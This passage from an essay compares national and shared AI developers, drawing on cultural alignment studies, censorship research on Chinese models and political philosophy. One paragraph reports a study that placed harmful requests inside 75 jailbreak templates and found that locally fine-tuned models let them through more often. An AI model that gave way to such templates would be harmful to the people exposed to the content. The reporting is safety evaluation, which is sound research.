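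No model fell in India's quarter of the map, where people hold traditional and "survival" values. When the researchers asked the questions in English without mentioning India, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the six Indian models was. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global ones about 20 per cent closer to India, but the Indian ones only 6 per cent. Under some prompts, Sarvam-M was closer to India than the average American was. Mistral 3.1, the French model its developer built it from, was closer still, so the Indian training probably does not explain Sarvam-M's closeness.

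For the opinion polls, the researchers calculated how far each model leaned towards one country or the other:

lean = (S(model, India) − S(model, US)) / (1 − S(India, US))

The similarity between two sets of answers ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose Indians' and Americans' answers to a question have a similarity of 0.5, and a model's answers have a similarity of 0.6 to the Indians' and 0.7 to the Americans'. The model's lean is (0.6 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.2, or 20 per cent of the largest possible lean towards the United States. Sarvam-M leaned 22 per cent towards the United States, more than Mistral did. No model leaned significantly towards India when the questions were in English, and two did when they were in Hindi, but only by 7 and 4 per cent.

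One poll question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Thirty per cent of Indians called it very good and 17 per cent very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent, and the American model Llama 3.1 gave it 99 per cent. Many Indians would welcome that answer, so matching a poll is a doubtful goal on some of these questions. But the two models answered almost identically, so Sarvam-M's developer seems unlikely to have deliberated about what an Indian model should say.

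The results on practices are harder to dismiss. Every model scored better on American customs than on Indian ones, though the American questions may have been easier. It is fairer to compare each Indian model with the model its developer started from, because both answered the same questions about India.

| Starting model | Indian model | Starting model's score | Indian model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
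| Llama 2 | Gajendra | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 | Airavata | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

Sarvam-M lost much more on etiquette. When a question named only the country, Sarvam-M judged 35 per cent of the Indian scenes correctly, compared with 61 per cent for Mistral and 33 per cent for guessing. In one scene, a guest passed the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Sarvam-M rated this acceptable, but Mistral did not.

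The researchers also repeated the earlier experiment with short texts about food, festivals and public figures. Of 115 Indian participants, 24 wrote without AI, 36 had suggestions from GPT-4o and 55 had suggestions from Sarvam-M. For foods and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. It proposed Diwali where GPT-4o proposed Christmas, but also suggested celebrating India's Independence Day with a barbecue. For 26 participants, the researchers told Sarvam-M that the writer was Indian. Its first suggestions were then all Indian, but its descriptions still read like a travel brochure, with "spices that tell a story". On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity to texts Indians wrote alone was 0.559 for texts written with GPT-4o and 0.575 for texts written with Sarvam-M.

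Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of Indian training data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra relied heavily on English examples machine-translated into Hindi or other Indian languages. These teach a model Hindi words for situations that English speakers wrote about. A foreign starting model cannot be the only cause, because Krutrim-2, which an Indian company appears to have trained from scratch, also leaned towards the United States. The data shortage is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it by retraining one of these models on better data. The six models are also small and no longer new, and Sarvam is among several companies building much larger ones.

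### Home models in five other countries

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave ten models questions about six societies, mostly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the societies. It omits the United States, where GPT-4o was developed.

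| Society | Home or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| France | Mistral-123B (Mistral) | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.7 | 87.6 |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3 (AI Sweden) | 61.4 | 95.1 |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3 (SCBX) | 45.8 | 72.7 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on its home country. HyperClovaX still did far better on Korea than Mistral's and Alibaba's large models, which scored 57.2 and 55.9, so a home developer can make a real difference. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3, which were built from Meta's Llama 3, show no such benefit, as both scored slightly below Llama 3 itself.

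Exams test knowledge, and a model can know which holidays Koreans celebrated under the Joseon dynasty without sharing any Korean values. Fifteen native speakers, covering six languages, therefore also rated longer answers without knowing which model had written them. HyperClovaX scored 4.7 out of 5 for cultural fit when it continued a Korean novel, ahead of GPT-4o at 4.3. GPT-4o led by 4.8 to 4.3 on questions about Korean customs. With so few raters, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The gap on Norwegian customs, where Nordic-Llama3 scored 1.8 and GPT-4o scored a perfect 5.0, is probably too large to be due to chance.

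Chae and colleagues also tested safety by inserting ten requests for harmful material into 75 known templates for getting round a model's safeguards. These attacks succeeded against Llama 3 in 15.6 per cent of attempts, and against Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 two to three times as often. Among models from smaller companies, the success rate ranged from 32.2 to 73.6 per cent. The researchers used only one kind of attack, and developers may have improved their safeguards since. But the result supports an argument for a single developer, because local training can weaken safeguards that another company built, and this has more chances to happen when there are more developers.

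### Newer regional models

Tests from 2026 are more encouraging about knowledge. *SEA-NLI* (2026) measures whether a model can work out cultural relationships between things familiar in Southeast Asia. A version of SEA-LION, which Singapore's national AI programme develops for the region, averaged 81.9 points in local languages, compared with 78.7 for GPT-5.4. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that SEA-LION's developers have since added Malay and Burmese to their own tests, which now cover seven regional languages. The Filipino tests include everyday situations that native speakers helped to write, and the model must now produce an appropriate reply, as a tutor would, instead of choosing one from a list.

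Local training has not always closed the gap. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), human graders scored models' open-ended answers about the culture of the Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups. Google's Gemini scored five times as high for knowledge as the next-best model. AfriqueQwen, an African adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen, did about as well as general models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3.

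Newer evidence about values is less favourable to national models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 224 dilemmas, each with two acceptable options. The second option was usually more secular or put more weight on individual choice and equality. Averaged over the four roles the models took, such as adviser or judge of someone else's conduct, the nine American models chose the second option 55 to 84 per cent of the time and the eight Russian models 58 to 73 per cent, entirely within the American range. Two of the Russian models, Yandex's Alice and YandexGPT, gave identical answers to every dilemma they could both answer, so strictly there were only seven.

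No Russians answered the same dilemmas, so the test cannot show whether the Russian models suit Russians better. An average score can also hide differences between situations. In earlier work, Didenko and colleagues found that YandexGPT and another Russian model, GigaChat, chose strongly individualist answers in some situations and strongly collectivist ones in others. They link this to a theory that Russian society has two cultural cores.

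### Whose model is underneath?

Many national models are built on foreign ones. In *Speaking in Code*, Noor and Kanitroj (2025) counted 35 models that researchers released for Southeast Asia between 2020 and 2024. Most developers fine-tuned a foreign model because training one from scratch costs far more and needs more text than they had. Until 2022, all of those foreign models were American. In 2024, a quarter of the region's new models were built on the Chinese model Qwen, and Noor and Kanitroj worry that it may add assumptions acceptable to the Chinese government to the Western ones already in the region's models.

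Three projects trained their own base models. Vietnam's PhoGPT was trained on 102 billion tokens of Vietnamese. Malaysia's MaLLaM was trained on 90 billion tokens of Malaysian material, which volunteers helped collect so that the model would depend less on English assumptions. Southeast Asian languages made up 13 per cent of the training data for the first version of SEA-LION, compared with less than 0.5 per cent for Llama 2, though English still made up 64 per cent of SEA-LION's data.

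SEA-LION's developers later changed course and built their fourth version on Qwen and Google's Gemma. The model that beat GPT-5.4 was based on Qwen. The project therefore improved its models' knowledge of the region but came to depend on other developers' base models. Bielik, the Polish model, is also an adaptation of a global model, according to *The Masked Advantage* (2026), and so are AceGPT for Arabic and Meltemi for Greek. Jais-2, from the United Arab Emirates, is one of the exceptions.

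These projects should not all be called failures. Noor and Kanitroj found that most Southeast Asian developers wanted to serve people whom the large companies neglected, not to compete with OpenAI or Google. A model that handles Burmese well can be worth building even if its moral outlook comes from California, though it then remedies only the poor service in Burmese and leaves the problem of foreign values unsolved.

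### How alike are different developers' answers?

Developers with nothing obvious in common may also produce similar models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests from real users to 25 models, 50 times each. A program converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and compared them, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. The developer's country made little difference. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Asked to describe some phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

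How worrying these scores are depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. When they compared answers that expressed quite different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical score was still 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest scores between models are therefore about the same as the scores for answers that express different ideas.

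Some repetition remains even after accounting for this criticism. Two answers from the same model scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as two answers with different ideas. In a new test of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5 per cent of the metaphors about time mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers for comparison, there is no way to tell whether people would be more original. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

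*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models with published weights 390 requests in 13 languages, each of which at least three people had already answered. The average similarity was 0.857 between repeated answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Using several models instead of one therefore closed 53.5% of the gap between one model and a group of people, (0.857 − 0.750) / (0.857 − 0.657). The models came from five developers, and the average similarity for every pair of developers was at least 0.717, higher than the 0.657 between people.

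The human answers were about a quarter as long as the models'. Cutting all answers to the same length hardly changed the result for repeated answers from one model, but the researchers did not run that check on answers from different models. Ten of the 13 languages are European and none is South Asian. Davey and colleagues also found that a model's answers tended to be more alike in languages it translated well. If this pattern holds more widely, improving a model's Icelandic could make its Icelandic answers more uniform.

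None of these three studies measured values. If one model's advice to the woman in Tbilisi put her duty to her father first and another's put her own life first, both answers would mention fathers, daughters and care homes, and the program might score them as very similar. Two advertisements for phone cases could also be nearly identical without doing obvious harm to anyone's culture.

Studies of cultural judgement address the question more directly. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' predictions with what people in 90 societies consider appropriate in 150 everyday situations. GPT-5.4's accuracy across situations correlated at 0.77 with Claude Opus 4.6's and at 0.71 with Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Where one company's model misjudged how societies differ, its competitors' models usually did too, so a user who switched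 would often meet the same mistakes. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compared ten models with people in ten countries and found that even when the models matched a country's prevailing opinion, they tended to exaggerate how far its people agreed.

The most direct evidence comes from *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for which Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. They found that people's preferences varied significantly more than the answers of 21 leading models, so a person could have tried all 21 without finding one that answered as she would have liked.

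### Real and nominal plurality

Typhoon, Nordic-Llama3, Airavata and Gajendra come from different developers in three countries, but all four started from versions of Meta's Llama. A government choosing among them therefore has only a nominal plurality to choose from. The plurality becomes real to the extent that developers make their own decisions at each stage where values enter a model.

A developer's choice of training data can measurably change the values a model expresses. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek removed material reflecting specifically American views from the data for its DeepSeek-V2 model, and that the model then did worse on tests of agreement with American values. But a Georgian developer that filtered out American opinions would still need enough Georgian writing about parents, work and religion to replace them.

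A developer that starts from another company's base model inherits the effects of that company's data choices. It can still change the model a good deal, as Silma's distance from Google's Gemini suggests. But a single developer that let Georgia do its own post-training would give Georgians much the same freedom as a national company that borrowed a base model. The cultural case for a national developer is therefore strong on this point only if the developer trains its own base model or can choose among base models that really differ.

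Local raters can express their values only if the answers they choose between differ enough. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual method of collecting ratings fails here because the candidate answers are too alike. If both answers tell the daughter to think of her own needs first, a Georgian who disagrees cannot show it by choosing one. The researchers instead prompted a model to produce deliberately different answers, and further training then captured people's differing preferences much better. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of nearly 200,000 comparisons by people in the five countries. A single developer could use such a collection as easily as a national developer could.

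The specification shows why plurality can be real even when models give similar answers. If Indians debated military rule and decided that their model should condemn it, that would be an Indian decision even though an American model gives the same answer. Under a single developer, a people loses the power to decide otherwise. Tests of models' answers cannot detect that power, so a country also needs to know who wrote the specification and who can change it.

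Finally, a developer can undo its independence by training on another model's output. Having a stronger model write thousands of training answers is much cheaper than paying people to write them, but the new model may learn the stronger one's opinions and tone along with its skills. Some developers also have models play the part of local people and train on the results, which can reproduce the role-playing model's stereotypes, as Yao and colleagues warn. Jiang and colleagues suspect that text from other models, or shared sources of data, may explain why DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o use the same phrases, but they cannot check because neither company publishes its training data. Fully open projects such as Switzerland's Apertus do publish theirs, so outsiders can look for copied material in Apertus, which they cannot do with most of the models that governments call sovereign. *Apertus 1.5* (2026)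 also reports results on cultural knowledge, bias and safety.

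## Whose culture would a national developer protect?

Self-determination belongs to peoples, but governments and companies build national AI models. About 6 per cent of Georgia's population are ethnic Azerbaijanis, most of them Muslim. Suppose Georgia trains its own model, and a woman in Marneuli, a mostly Azerbaijani town, asks it in Azerbaijani whether to move her widowed father into a care home. The model answers in clumsy Azerbaijani, with the advice an Orthodox Georgian family might give. It spares an Orthodox Georgian in Tbilisi the values of a foreign developer, but the woman in Marneuli still gets advice based on another culture's values.

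The objection behind this example runs as follows.

1. A foreign developer wrongs a people if it fixes the values of systems they depend on and they can neither change nor refuse those systems.
2. What makes this wrong is the people's lack of control, whatever the developer's nationality.
3. A minority may have as little control over a national developer as a small nation has over a foreign one.
4. A national developer can therefore wrong a minority in the same way.

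A nationalist might reject step 2 and say that rule by foreigners is worse in itself. Margalit and Raz could not make this objection, because they value self-government only for what it does for a group's members. The argument doesn't excuse a single developer, since one wrong does not cancel another. But it means a government cannot claim a cultural right for its whole population merely because it governs that population. The problem would remain even if every country built its own model, because the world has roughly 7,000 languages and fewer than 200 states.

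### Protecting a group and restricting its members

In *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001), Kymlicka distinguishes "external protections", which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, from "internal restrictions", which stop its own members from dissenting. He rejects external protections that let the group dominate another group, and internal restrictions that take away members' basic civil or political rights.

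A government that refuses foreign AI will describe its refusal as an external protection. By Kymlicka's test, whether it is one depends partly on how the government treats the peoples within its borders. He writes that the Québécois may assert national rights against the rest of Canada only if they respect the national rights of Aboriginal peoples inside Quebec. The Cree of northern Quebec asserted their own rights in 1995. Days before Quebec voted on independence, they held a separate referendum, in which about 96 per cent of voters chose to stay with Canada.

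A rule that protects a culture can also restrict its members. Quebec's school law protects French against English, but it also stops French-speaking parents from choosing an English school. In *Culture Constrains*, the legal scholar Janet Halley criticises defenders of cultural rights, including Kymlicka, for being too optimistic about culture as a source of liberation and playing down how much it constrains its own members.

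Chandran Kukathas (1992), in *Are there any Cultural Rights?*, objects to the distinction for a different reason. He thinks groups have no rights beyond those of the individuals who choose to associate, so outsiders should leave even an illiberal group alone as long as its members are free to leave. According to Kymlicka's *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*, Kukathas asks only for a legal right to leave, and objects to making minority children learn a core curriculum or the national language. On this view, a strict religious community could give its children an AI tutor that never mentioned other ways of life.

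The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, sees a tension between women's equality and preserving cultures. Much of groups' control over women happens at home, where a test based on civil and political rights may miss it. A girl whose tutor had prepared her only for marriage would keep her legal right to leave but might lack the skills and confidence to use it. Okin wants the state to act against customs that make leaving so difficult, but she denies wanting to eliminate minority cultures. In *Susan Okin Responds*, she asks governments to consult a group's women, especially younger ones, separately from its spokesmen, because older women may owe their standing to the existing rules.

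Okin's argument is stronger in the case of children, because they did not choose the association. Even Kukathas's more permissive standard is difficult for a country to meet, because emigrating is much harder than leaving a club or a church. A national developer would come closest to meeting that standard if citizens could freely use foreign models instead.

### "Core socialist values"

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Developers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. *The party's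 AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a national standard that requires developers to discard any training-data source with more than 5 per cent "illegal or undesirable" information.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, in 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

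The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it. ChatGLM refused least of the four models and was the only one released before the rules took effect. That fits the idea that regulation made the others more restrictive, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu stress that their comparison does not prove the cause.

A high refusal rate could mean only that a developer is cautious. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this by changing one feature of a request at a time. They asked ten models for the same political help but set the activity in China, in a foreign country or in a fictional place. The Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request could help people act together than on whether it criticised the government.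 They were more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people, even for a peaceful rally supporting the government.

Those results are strong evidence against describing the Chinese rules as protection from foreign values. The aim of keeping out foreign ideas would not explain why a model helps with a demonstration in an invented country but refuses the same help for one in Chengdu. The refusals mostly limit what Chinese people can do in their own country, which makes them an internal restriction in Kymlicka's sense. Kymlicka (1998) warns in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* that leaders who claim to defend a group's traditions may really be protecting their own power to interpret them.

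In Russia, as in China, the restrictions fall mainly on a developer's own public. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates when asked in Russian about political figures. Some of these refusals may reflect ignorance, because a model that admitted it did not know a person could also be counted as refusing.

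Foreign models offer Chinese speakers only a partial escape, because they too are more favourable to China's leaders in Chinese than in English. *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in July 2026, links this difference to state-coordinated media in the models' training data. A government can therefore influence a foreign model it has no power to regulate.

### When speaking a language well becomes a threat

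China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans. Together they make up less than 2 per cent of the population, and not all of them speak their group's language. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle these languages poorly because supporting them better would earn little money.

The state has begun to fill the gap. In 2023 China's education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in all four languages. The laboratory's website describes plans for a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would collect posts, images and videos, track topics and warn the authorities. In November 2025 China also announced a Tibetan-language model, according to Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025).

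Ryan and colleagues, whose work the Human Rights Foundation funded, rely largely on published statements and procurement records. These are good evidence of the laboratory's aims but little evidence of how well its systems work or how a Tibetan model would answer a Tibetan's questions. A model that understands Tibetan could help a herder fill in a form, but it could also let officials read millions of messages that their Chinese-language filters now miss.

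In *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, reports a similar fear among Roma. The developers of a model fluent in Romani had no government funding, but some people worry that others could use such a model to eavesdrop on Roma and police them more heavily. Roma live in many countries and are a majority in none, so they have no national developer of their own. Margalit and Raz's right to independence doesn't cover them either, because it requires a majority in a territory.

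Governments have long used language policy for their own ends. Kayser-Bril recalls that Moscow imposed the Cyrillic alphabet on the languages of the Soviet Union in the mid-1930s. His less sinister modern example is Spain, which in 2022 committed one billion euros over five years to language technology, including work on Basque, Catalan, Galician and Valencian. He suspects the central government also wants to outdo regional governments that favour independence. Even if he is right, Catalan speakers may gain from the spending, and they elect a regional government that can build its own tools. Roma have no comparable institution, so for them a good model is safe only if the law keeps the police from misusing it.

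### Indigenous claims against the state

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which all faced large Indigenous claims at home, voted against it but later endorsed it. Article 14 gives Indigenous peoples the right to run their own schools in their own languages, and Article 31 gives them control over their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. Under Article 19, states should seek their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them.

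The Declaration's demands closely fit a national AI project, although it is not binding and predates large language models. Suppose Norway's national library gave a Norwegian developer its recordings of Sámi elders. Even though the developer was Norwegian, the Sámi could object that nobody had asked their permission.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply this idea to data. They were a response to an earlier set, FAIR, under which researchers should make data easy to find and reuse. A developer of any nationality gains from open data, while the people recorded in it may gain nothing. Te Hiku Media applied similar reasoning to foreign companies, but Māori have also made claims over data held by their own government. After New Zealand's 2018 census received no forms for about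 a third of Māori, the national statistics agency agreed to work with tribal leaders on how to govern data about Māori.

Indigenous peoples may even trust an international body more than their own state. According to Kymlicka, many Native American leaders do not want the US Supreme Court to have the last word on their rights because it is "the court of their conquerors" and long approved the seizure of their land. Many would accept international monitoring of how they treated their own members if it also covered how the United States kept its treaties with them. A single developer could offer an international tribunal for disputes about AI. But Intelsat for AGI would give votes only to states, so a people in conflict with its government would have to ask that government to represent it.

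### Can citizens vote a national developer out?

Defenders of national AI have a good reply to much of this. Self-government is imperfect everywhere, but people can challenge their own government's decisions. Georgians who disliked their national model could vote against the minister responsible, go to court or complain in a newspaper. They could not vote out a company in California, and their country would have almost no influence in an Intelsat for AGI.

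How much this helps a minority depends on whether it can ever be on the winning side. Suppose that 6 per cent of voters are Azerbaijani and vote together. If the other 94 per cent split 49 to 45, the Azerbaijanis decide the result, because 45 and 6 make 51. If the others split 80 to 14 against the Azerbaijanis' position, the Azerbaijanis lose. Votes on taxes are often close, while votes on the national language or religion are more likely to be lopsided.

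Kymlicka argues that a fair vote does not settle such questions. He imagines the United Nations voting freely to merge all the countries of the Americas into one Spanish-speaking state, and knows of no English-speaking Canadian or American who would accept the result. National minorities are in much the same position within their own countries, so he thinks they need self-government, guaranteed representation or a veto over decisions that affect their cultural survival. An independent court can enforce such guarantees against a majority if the minority has reason to trust the court.

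A free press matters for a different reason. Journalists can find and count the posts that a censor deletes from a website, but only the user who asked sees a model's refusal, as Liu and colleagues point out. Citizens can contest a national model's values only if they know them, so reporters and researchers need to be free to test the model and publish the results.

South Korea meets these conditions fairly well. In *소버린 AI 시대, 우리가 기억해야 할 것들* (2026), a column in the weekly Hankyoreh 21, Lee Kwang-suk asks whose sovereignty "sovereign AI" serves. Lee recalls that students and amateurs wrote Korean-language software in the 1980s and gave it away. He says officials and large companies now run the national AI project and treat citizens mainly as a source of data. He fears that a model built around "standard Korean" would hasten the decline of regional dialects and migrants' languages. The government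 may ignore him, but he can publish this criticism in a national magazine, and voters can act on it.

In China the reply fails almost completely. Citizens cannot vote the government out, courts do not overrule the Communist Party, and China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023. A national model can also refuse to help people organise, which weakens the opposition that is supposed to correct it. A foreign developer that nobody in China elected may threaten a Uyghur less than a national one does.

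### The user, the community or the state

A developer could let each government, each community or each user set a model's default advice. Suppose Georgia has 100 adults. Of the 94 who speak Georgian, 65 want advice on family matters to draw on Orthodox tradition and 29 want it to be secular. Of the six who speak Azerbaijani, four want Islamic advice and two want secular.

| Who chooses | Default advice | Adults who get advice they do not want |
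|---|---|---|
| The state, by majority | Orthodox for everyone | 35 |
| Each language community, by majority | Orthodox in Georgian, Islamic in Azerbaijani | 31 |
| Each user | Whatever the user selects | 0 |

Letting the communities choose instead of the state helps only four people, because most of the disagreement is within each group. The case is invented, but Yao and colleagues' results suggest that real ones may resemble it. The four still have a serious complaint about state control, since they would lose every such vote. The two secular Azerbaijanis lose either way, and they may find it harder to defy their neighbours than a distant ministry.

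User control looks best in the table but has drawbacks not shown there. Many people never change a default setting, so whoever writes the default keeps much of the power. In some homes a husband or father would choose for everyone. And if each Azerbaijani family separately picked the tutor with the best Georgian or English, Azerbaijani could lose its place in the school even though most families wanted to keep it.

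Community control addresses that last problem, but it can hurt pupils who later need Georgian for university or a job. Kymlicka accepts that a common language can widen people's opportunities and make democratic debate easier, which gives the state a legitimate interest in what a tutor teaches. The state can also pay for a good tutor, which few communities the size of Marneuli could do themselves.

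These considerations support different answers for different uses. An adult asking for advice about her father should be able to choose the outlook behind it. A community has a stronger claim over the language and stories in its schools, provided that pupils also learn the national language and can consult sources other than the tutor. The state can reasonably require every tutor to cover the national examinations. A shared model could support all three arrangements at once. But if a treaty let each government customise the model for everyone on its territory, the woman in Marneuli would be no better off than she would be with a national developer.

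## Does value pluralism require several development centres?

A shared model could in principle serve the woman in Marneuli as well as a national one, so the case for several developers needs other support. Its supporters often appeal to value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine values which conflict and which nobody can rank on one scale. They argue that if values are so varied, no single organisation should build the AI that everyone uses.

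### From many values to many developers

In his 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin rejected the old belief that all good things must ultimately be compatible. Justice can conflict with generosity, and loyalty to one's family with loyalty to one's country. Someone who chooses between them gives up something valuable, and no calculation can prove the choice right. Berlin thought this was why people prize the freedom to choose. The woman in Tbilisi faces such a choice, since her duty to her father and her wish for a life of her own are both good reasons.

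Berlin held that some rules are so old and so widely accepted that breaking them is inhuman. His examples of such violations include torture and ordering children to denounce their parents. His pluralism is therefore compatible with every version of a model sharing a common minimum of rules.

The argument from pluralism to several developers would run like this:

1. There are many genuine values, and no single scale ranks them.
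2. A technology that many peoples depend on should therefore not impose one ranking on all of them.
3. A single developer would impose one ranking.
4. Therefore the world needs several developers.

Step 3 is the weak step, because one developer could give Georgia and Japan models with different specifications, just as one printer can produce Bibles, Korans and atheist pamphlets. A model is less neutral than a printing press, since somebody must decide how it answers a user who has stated no preference, but a different body could decide this in each country. Value pluralism is an objection to having one specification for everyone, and the objection would still apply if ten developers all adopted the same specification.

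Pluralism does not put culture above safety either, because that would be a fixed ranking of values, which pluralists reject. Berlin says that a people's liberty to live as it wishes must be weighed against other values, including equality, security and public order.

Four further claims could complete the argument: a country that needs a developer's permission to customise a model is not free, progress depends on independent experiments, a single developer's mistakes would affect everyone, and a country with no alternative developer cannot bargain with the one it has.

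### Customising by permission

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of a master. In the magazine Persuasion, he illustrated this with the Roman image of a slave whose master is kind and gullible. The slave does nearly everything he likes, but the Romans did not consider him free, because his master could interfere at any time.

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) applies this to whole peoples. On his account, another body dominates a people if it can remove, penalise or misrepresent their options without being under their control. He says multinational companies can do this, as can treaty bodies such as the World Bank. A single developer could do all three to Georgia by withdrawing a model, raising its price or quietly changing the answers it gives pupils. Georgia might still be in the slave's position even if it had exactly the specification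 it wanted. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable in June 2026, on its own government's orders, shows how quickly such a power can take effect.

This does not show that Georgia needs several developers. Pettit thinks citizens are free under a single state if they share control of it on equal terms, so that someone who loses a dispute can attribute the loss to bad luck rather than a hostile will. A shared developer could meet a similar standard if all its members had accepted the rules that bound it and an independent body enforced them. Majority voting would not be enough. Pettit points out that a permanent minority lives under an alien will even in a democracy, and Slovenia would be a permanent minority on most boards.

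Pettit also distinguishes constraints that a state endorses by treaty from those that others force on it. But consent may count for less as time passes. Berlin, summarising the French liberal Benjamin Constant, asks whether a person who consents to oppression is any less oppressed. A country that joined a treaty in 2030 and could not leave in 2040 without losing the systems that ran its hospitals would be under a power it had once chosen. Constant also thought that how much power someone holds matters more than who holds it. If he was right, moving a monopoly from a company to an international body removes only part of the danger.

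Pettit's argument has two limits. He defines domination as requiring someone able to interfere intentionally, so it does not cover values that a model picks up by accident from its training data. And a people can claim only those liberties that all peoples can exercise together without harming one another. He therefore excludes contributing one-sidedly to climate change or to the spread of drug-resistant bacteria. If training the most advanced models is as dangerous as Hausenloy and colleagues believe, it should probably be excluded too. Georgia could then demand secure use of a model, but not the right to build one.

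Having several developers would make Georgia more secure only if no single actor could cut off its access to all of them. Five competing American companies would keep prices down, but the US government could order all five to stop serving foreign users on the same day.

### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that because people are fallible, there should be "different experiments of living", short of injury to others, so that people can judge ways of life by their results. He credited Europe's progress to its "plurality of paths". In his account, each nation and class wanted to force the others onto its own path, but such attempts rarely had lasting success, and in time each accepted the good things the others had found. His contrast with China, which he believed had stood still for thousands of years, is bad history, but his general point about fallibility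 can stand without it.

Mill's remarks on schools come closest to the case of a single developer. He wrote that a general state education moulds people to be alike, in whatever way suits those in power. He thought the state should run schools only as "one among many competing experiments". He allowed an exception for societies that would otherwise have no proper schools, and defenders of a shared model could apply it to countries that cannot afford an advanced model of their own.

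Many experiments, however, do not need separate developers. Mill remarks that a man can get a coat to fit him only if a tailor makes it to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. One tailor can make many coats to measure, so the comparison supports customisation as much as competition. Georgia and Japan could use the same base model to test whether pupils learn better from a blunt or a gentle tutor.

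Separate development matters for experiments on the base model, such as training on fewer but better texts. A single developer could run several of these at once, especially in the version of MAGIC with up to ten laboratories, but it would still decide which ideas deserved a laboratory. As Mill put it, "originality is the one thing which unoriginal minds cannot feel the use of". In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) recalls that the early advances in deep learning, the method behind today's models, came mainly from just a few laboratories. Most AI researchers then preferred other approaches, and a single research body that followed majority opinion might never have funded that work.

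Mill's advice on public administration suggests a compromise. He wanted to spread power as widely as efficiency allows but to centralise information. A central office would collect what each district had learned, share it with the others and compel districts only to obey the general law. He accepted stronger powers for the board that supervised poor relief in England, because a district that managed its poor badly burdened its neighbours. The same reasoning supports central control of AI safety, because failures can harm other countries, and national control of the advice AI systems give about ageing parents, because its effects fall mainly within each country.

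### The same mistake everywhere

A single developer's mistakes would affect every country that used its models. Imagine any developer has a 10 per cent chance of making a serious mistake, and ten countries either share one developer or have one each.

| | One shared developer | Ten independent developers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of countries whose developer makes the mistake | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all ten countries get a faulty model | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
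| Chance that at least one developer makes the mistake | 10% | 65% |

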